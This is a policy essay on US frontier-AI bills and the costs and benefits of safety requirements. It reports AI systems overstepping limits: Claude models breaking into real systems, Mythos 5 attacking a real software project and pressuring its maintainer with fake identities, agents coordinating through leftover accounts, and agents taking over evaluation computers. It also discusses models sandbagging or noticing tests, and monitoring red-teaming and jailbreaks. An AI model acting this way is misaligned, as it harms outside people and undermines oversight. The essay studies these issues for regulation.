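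Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things Anthropic wants and that the company would revise the part about state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, a hostile commentary by thezvi, includes his statement and argues that a company circulating a bill is announcing what it would settle for. That seems right as a matter of bargaining. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

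Requiring a judge may be a good idea, even if the person proposing it has a stake in the outcome. The judge works for neither the company nor the administration, and courts can issue temporary orders within days when they have to. The weak point is the evidence, much of which would be technical and some of it secret. The developer would usually understand it better than anyone else in the courtroom.

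### Mandatory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act is the only one of these designs that fits Carpenter and Ezell's description of approval regulation, with tests and a veto that depends on them. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on November 10. Under the bill, as described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations, including the rules on which models are covered. Before first releasing a covered model or deploying a substantially modified one, the developer would give the NSA access to the model and information about its training and safety tests. The agency would check whether the model has serious hacking ability or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

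The review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

This default protects developers from indefinite delays, but an understaffed agency would approve models by failing to act. The FDA's original 60-day limit on refusing a drug carried the same risk, and later deadlines may have led the FDA to approve more unsafe drugs.

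The NSA's workload depends largely on what counts as a substantial modification. If five developers each submitted four models a year and every review took the full 60 days, the NSA would have about three reviews under way at any time. If each developer also had to submit its larger updates, and so made one submission a month, the NSA would have about ten. A narrow definition would mean fewer reviews, but the NSA would rely more on developers' own descriptions of their changes.

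The main drawback of an NSA review is delay, since a harmless model would wait as long as a dangerous one. The length of the delay depends on when the review starts. Anthropic spent the weeks before Fable's launch on safety tests with outside groups. If the NSA tested at the same time, its review would add little delay. If it insisted on a finished model and started after everyone else, users would wait the full 30 or 60 days longer.

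When Gottheimer presented the bill in September, he said it "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He argues that private testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. The point about clearances is persuasive for hacking, where the NSA knows things that no private tester does, but less so for biology, which is not the agency's specialty. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would instead put the evaluation program in the Energy Department. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with the program's demands for information, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

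### Too much power or too little

The best argument against giving officials a veto is that they might use it against companies they dislike. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this concern about the June executive order, which lets the government help choose who gets early access to a model. He warned of "potential weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration.

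He could cite several events from the months around the suspension. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge called that move "Orwellian". The new head of CAISI, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because White House officials worried about his ties to the company. Because officials gave no reasons, nobody can rule out that the June directive was retaliation, but these events don't prove it, and the government lifted the directive fairly quickly.

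The FRONTIER Act addresses this fear better than the present position does, but less well than Anthropic's draft. It requires written reasons, but the Secretary makes the final decision and does not need the agreement of the Under Secretary, whom he appoints. Requiring a judge to agree first would protect better against abuse but delay the response to a real emergency. Congress could get most of the benefits of both judicial approval and speed by letting the Secretary's order take effect immediately and expire within a week or so unless a judge confirmed it.

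A related complaint is that safety rules protect big companies from small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned companies against using safety fears to lobby for a regulatory "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The complaint is strong against the unpublished federal framework but much weaker against the FRONTIER Act's audits, which apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion. The Act would give incumbents a subtler advantage, because safety plans must draw on "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the largest developers will have written most of them.

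Other critics think the government would still have too little power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group found the June draft, from which the FRONTIER Act later grew, too weak for the dangers of advanced AI. Their case is strongest for models that anyone can download. The FRONTIER Act treats such a release as a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a report. If the model then proves dangerous, the Secretary can order the developer to stop distributing it, but thousands of people may already have copies. A check after release therefore does very little for these models, and Gottheimer's 30 days seem a small burden.

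The FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and its emergency orders can stop development as well as release. A review tied to release or deployment, by contrast, could let a company run a dangerous model internally for months without seeking approval.

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is aimed at laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. One national rule would spare developers much duplicate paperwork. But if the rule proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen it, and Congress has yet to pass any law of this kind.

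### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined package. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) reports that Senate Republican leader John Thune has been working on a separate draft with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

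The White House has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, six companies signed a one-page accord, agreeing to monitor their models, check that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors and have a board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the president called this approach "self-policing". He also called the accord "morally binding", but it has no other binding force.

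At a meeting on December 3, companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will report to the companies' own boards. If officials decided before those deadlines that a model was too dangerous to leave on sale, they would probably have to send another private letter.

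## Which requirements on AI developers are worth their cost

The American bills and the White House accord draw on much the same list of requirements: incident reports, published safety plans, outside review, tests for dangerous capabilities, protection against theft and, in one bill, a waiting period before release. Their costs differ widely. Reporting an incident can take a few days of staff time, while delaying a leading model by a month could cost the developer and its customers hundreds of millions of dollars.

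### A break-even rule

A requirement is worth its cost if

*C* ≤ *F* × Δ*p* × *H*

Here *C* is what the requirement costs, *H* is the harm a disaster would do, and Δ*p* is how much the requirement cuts the chance of that disaster. *F* is the disproportion factor, which is 1 in an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits and can reach about 10 under Britain's ALARP duty. Dividing the cost by *F* × *H* gives the smallest cut that would justify the requirement. These are the results for a requirement that costs $50 million:

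| Harm from the disaster | Cut needed, factor of 1 | Cut needed, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 percentage points | 0.5 |
| $10 billion | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| $100 billion | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At a factor of 1, a requirement's cost can't exceed the expected loss it prevents. A $50 million requirement aimed at a $1 billion accident must therefore lower the chance of the accident by at least 5 percentage points, which is possible only if the chance was already at least 5 percent. For a $100 billion disaster, lowering the chance from 0.15 percent to 0.10 percent is enough to justify the same requirement.

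People can usually estimate the cost, and sometimes the harm, to within a factor of a few, but they disagree far more about the probability. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI systems taking control from people would be roughly even. Christiano led safety at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that many premises of such arguments are still strongly disputed.

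Suppose a skeptic puts the same chance at 1 in 1,000, and both accept that a $50 million requirement would remove a hundredth of the risk. On Christiano's figure, the requirement would cut the chance by 0.5 percentage points, which would be worth $500 million, ten times the cost, even if the harm were only $100 billion. On the skeptic's figure, it would be worth $1 million and would fail even with a disproportion factor of 10. HSE's factors allow for estimates that are wrong by a factor of about three, but these two estimates differ by a factor of 500.

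### Measuring parts of the risk

Regulators can judge a requirement without taking a side on how well it works. They only need to know whether it reduces the risk of disaster by more than the break-even amount, which is very small for a cheap requirement. A $1 million requirement aimed at a $100 billion disaster breaks even if it lowers the probability of that disaster by 1 in 100,000, and some skeptics would accept that it does.

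They can also split the probability into steps and measure the ones that can be measured. The chance that AI helps someone carry out a biological attack depends on whether anyone tries, whether they get past the model's safeguards, and whether the model's help makes the difference. Nobody can measure the first, but testers can work on the other two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tried to find universal jailbreaks, which defeat all of a model's safety rules. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The testers still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and a few hours would hardly discourage a determined attacker.

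A third method is for a regulator to plant disguised sabotage in a developer's monitoring system and count how much goes undetected. METR has tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents by attacking it, and thezvi summed up the result in *AI #192* as "more work left to do". Nobody knows how often real sabotage occurs, but if the planted examples resemble it, replacing a monitor that misses 20 percent of them with one that misses 10 percent would halve the share of sabotage that goes undetected.

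### Incident reports and safety plans

Incident reports are meant to stop one company's accident from happening again at another. In 2026 Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August it began assembling transcripts to share with METR and noticed a set that its search had missed, which led it to the fourth case, from January.

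A duty to report within 72 hours would not have revealed the January incident any sooner, because nobody knew about it, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to look for incidents. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and it found nothing else as serious. If each review cost 10 cents in computing, which is a guess, the reviews cost about $920,000. To justify that cost, they would need to cut the probability of a $1 billion accident by roughly 0.1 percentage points, if costs and benefits are weighed equally (a factor of 1).

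Reporting would plausibly help. AISI had an accident of its own in July 2026, after giving models internet access during hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. A public report of the January break-in would have given AISI a reason to revisit it. Reporting costs little and delays nothing, so it would be worth requiring even if only a few reports changed what anyone did.

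Published safety plans are harder to defend on the evidence. A plan should make a company decide what it will do about a dangerous ability before a model has it, and let outsiders complain if it does something else. But the company can rewrite the plan. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, calls the current version of Anthropic's plan "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin complained that the new version had abandoned promises to slow down or stop unilaterally when Anthropic could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility.

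David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for each major launch. He resigned in 2026, saying that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as wanting people to look deeper than specific rules or new laws and examine the companies' culture. If the person who wrote the documents thinks they fall short, a law that requires more of them will probably not change much by itself.

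Published reports give other people something to check. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the 186-page report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier, in one of its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. If 50 people each spent four weeks on the report at $10,000 a week, it would cost $2 million, a small amount if the work helps a company find gaps like that one. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans, so a national requirement would add little to their costs.

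### Outside review

An outside reviewer can catch a company being more confident than its evidence allows. The best example is METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing.

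Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

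A regulator would want to know why the risk is low. If it is low because the safeguards are good, it may stay low for a while, but if it is low because the models cannot do enough damage, it could rise with the next release. Someone who read only the public report would have seen the same rating either way and had less reason to doubt the monitoring.

METR's other reviews support the same conclusion. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that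 the risk was low but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Reviewers have thus repeatedly found weaknesses in a company's case for its own safety, though none of this shows that a review has prevented a disaster.

Reviews are also cheap. According to Mother Jones, four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. At $10,000 a week each, that would be $440,000, plus the time of the employees they interviewed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a one-month assessment. METR's investigation of the four break-ins had an initial term of eight weeks. These reviews looked at the companies and their existing models, so no release had to wait for them. If a new model had to sit idle for 11 weeks during a review, the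 delay would probably cost hundreds of times as much as the review.

The other drawback is the loss of confidentiality. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that his company's heavy redactions made METR's study of research speed harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing exactly what was behind the speedup would risk showing others how to go faster. That is a decent reason not to publish the evidence, but a regulator's reviewers could still see it in confidence.

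A legal duty to admit outside reviewers would matter most at companies that would otherwise refuse them, or would stop cooperating after a bad review. It might add less at Anthropic, which already invites reviewers in, but Mother Jones reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on. If a year of reviews at one developer cost $5 million, they would have to cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.05 percentage points to justify their cost at a factor of 1. Given what METR found with limited access, a reduction of that size seems likely enough to make the requirement worthwhile.

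### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Tests before release are meant to catch models that would help people do something they could not otherwise do, such as make a virus. The quick way to test a model is to ask it questions. Models have beaten experts on written biology tests, but those results do not show how much a model would help a beginner do the lab work.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half the participants could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. They worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour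 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received training only in safety and in how to use AI models.

In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. But the AI group got further through most of the steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

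Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. A regulator who relied on written tests or expert opinion would have overestimated the danger from those models and might have restricted them for little gain.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. By the usual formula, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part.

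The result also went out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had newer models by the time the paper came out the following February. Amodei has since written, in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that Anthropic saw "concerning results" in trials of this kind. Most people will have stopped using the models in a trial like this one within a year, whereas a drug trial stays useful for as long as doctors prescribe the drug.

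The paper gives no budget, but the participants put in about 22,600 hours. At $25 an hour, their pay alone would be around $570,000, and the laboratory and staff probably cost more than that. If every new model had to wait for an eight-week trial, the delay would be a bigger problem than the expense.

The trial can narrow the break-even calculation. Suppose the yearly chance that an untrained group causes a $100 billion epidemic without AI is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure), and that AI raises it in the same proportion as success on a typical laboratory task. The central estimate of 1.4 times would add about $4 million a year of expected harm, and the upper estimate of 2.6 times about $16 million. A $50 million requirement that removed all of this added harm would fail on both estimates at a factor of 1. At a factor of 10, it would fail on the central estimate and pass on the upper one.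 The trial therefore narrows the added harm to a fourfold range, but the factor still has to be chosen and the starting probability is still a guess.

A sensible rule would probably require quick tests on every covered model, and a laboratory trial perhaps once a year or when the quick tests show a big jump. The laboratory trials would show how much the quick tests overstate the risk. No other duty provides this evidence before harm occurs, because incident reports come afterwards and outside reviewers have little to assess without test results.

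Acting on the tests also costs money. Anthropic blocks many biology questions because it wants to miss almost no dangerous ones, and Amodei concedes that this produces a lot of false alarms. He says that biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and that competitors advertise looser ones. Like false rejections of products, these refusals encourage avoidance, because a researcher who gets tired of them can switch to a company with weaker filters. A filtering standard would therefore do more good if it applied to every leading developer.

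### When the test itself does harm

An AI model tested with internet access can harm people outside the test, whereas a drug that fails a trial harms, at worst, the people in the trial. In July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven models try to break into them. It let the models use the internet, because a human attacker could, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking.

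In 10 of the 122 runs, the models took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, which the maintainer refused to do. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

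AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. Errors in some of the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but they did not explain every case. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding monitoring that can stop a run in progress.

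Those precautions are a small burden compared with an accident, and any law that requires dangerous tests should also require the precautions. One expert told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Another was wary of rushing to legislate after every incident and thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures.

The accident was also a reason to test, because it exposed a fault in Mythos 5 more than a month after Anthropic had released the model to selected customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 bad runs out of 43 for the model, or about one in five. A fault that appeared only once in 100 runs would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of showing up in those 43. Investigators addressed this problem by replaying the test from moments when things were already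 going wrong. From one such point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays and three other models in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Replays show in relatively few runs which models behave worse after reaching such a point, but not how often a model will reach it by itself.

The October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the incident in a simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. AISI repeatedly edited the model's notes to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attacks did not become less frequent (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*). The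 model often attacked even though it said, when asked directly, that doing so would hurt someone.

A developer might argue that bad behavior in a test does not count if the model believed the scenario was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to still treat such behavior as important evidence. Regulators worry more about the opposite error, since a model might behave well only because it recognizes the test. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's August report considers whether models deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of noticing tests than the previous version.

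A regulator can learn more from a bad test result than from a good one, because a model may behave better when it notices it is being tested. A pass should carry less weight when the model seems to have noticed the test. The regulator should also want records of what the model did when nobody was testing it, which is another reason to have incident reports and outside reviewers who can read those records.

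### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief could remove the safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. Testing and waiting are of little use if someone steals the model in the meantime.

There is little public evidence on how well developers protect their models. According to thezvi, hired testers recently got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software. That access falls far short of copying the model weights, but it shows that a company's security depends partly on its suppliers. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive.

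Developers have good reason to protect models that were expensive to build, so they would do some of this spending without a law, but too little. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $20 billion, and a $100 million security program would make the theft 1 percentage point less likely. The program would save the developer an expected $50 million, so the developer would not pay for it voluntarily. The expected savings for everyone, including the developer, would be $250 million, which justifies requiring the program even at a factor of 1.

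The same controls also protect against the model itself. In what Christiano calls the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Limiting who can reach those computers and what can leave them would make both kinds of failure less likely, and both benefits should be weighed against the cost of the controls.

Security need not delay a release, but it slows down researchers every day, and developers have not published figures on how much. It also does not prevent distillation, in which a competitor copies some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, without stealing anything from the company's computers. If anyone will be able to download a model's weights, strict protection makes sense only until the release.

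### A wait before release

A waiting period is the most expensive of these requirements, and what it achieves depends on what people do in the meantime. When Anthropic held back its Mythos models in 2026, it gave selected partners early access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi thought that a general release would have given attackers undiscovered flaws in essentially all the world's software. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems because of the delay. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has counted the attacks it prevented, but the delay was meant to get software fixed, which more testing of the models could not have done.

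A fixed waiting period for every model is much harder to justify. Suppose each new model is worth $200 million a month more to its developer and customers than the one it replaces. At a factor of 1, delaying one dangerous model by a month would be worth the cost only if it cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points. If the law delayed 20 models a year by a month each to catch the one that was dangerous, the total cost would be $4 billion, and delaying the dangerous model would have to cut that chance by at least 4 percentage points.

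The wait should therefore depend on a test result and end when the defenders have finished. Waiting is more useful against hacking than against biological threats, because a software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than any of the proposed waiting periods. For biological threats, better filters will usually help more than an extra month. Where outside testing and early access for defenders are already compulsory, a separate waiting period may only add delay.

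### Precaution and the cost of delay

Christiano's case for precaution does not depend on his coin-flip estimate. He expects AI to start automating AI research within the next year or two, which would leave little time to learn from mistakes. He wants developers to slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if necessary. On this view, people could not undo an AI takeover, but they can make up for a slow year of progress.

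But delay is also irreversible for the people who die during it. Suppose new models would speed up medical research enough to save 100,000 lives a year. A general delay of one month would then lead to about 8,300 deaths. To save as many lives as it lost, the delay would have to cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by 0.083 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of such a disaster at 50 percent will find that easy to believe, but if the risk is 1 in 1,000, a single month would have to remove more than four fifths of it. Fewer lives would be lost if doctors and researchers could make do with existing models, as they often could.

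Delay can also weaken security. A bank cannot use a model to find holes in its systems while the model is waiting for approval, and foreign developers may not wait. Amodei adds that a company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively from the frontier. This argument serves the interests of leading companies, but it may still be right.

Extreme stakes also make the break-even rule nearly useless. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, a $50 million requirement passes if it has a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing it. Supporters of almost any proposal could claim that, even for proposals that contradict each other, such as withholding a model from everyone and giving it to defenders immediately. When the stakes are this high, whether a requirement lowers the risk at all matters more than whether it breaks even, because some requirements could raise it. A careless test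 can result in an attack on a stranger's software, and a badly chosen limit can push developers toward riskier training methods.

Regulators can rank requirements by how much risk each is likely to remove for the money and time it takes. Precaution is a good reason to adopt reporting, outside review and theft protection before anyone has proved the danger, because they cause little delay, and reporting and outside review also improve the estimates used in the ranking. It is a weaker reason to hold back every model for a month, unless someone will use that month to make the release safer.
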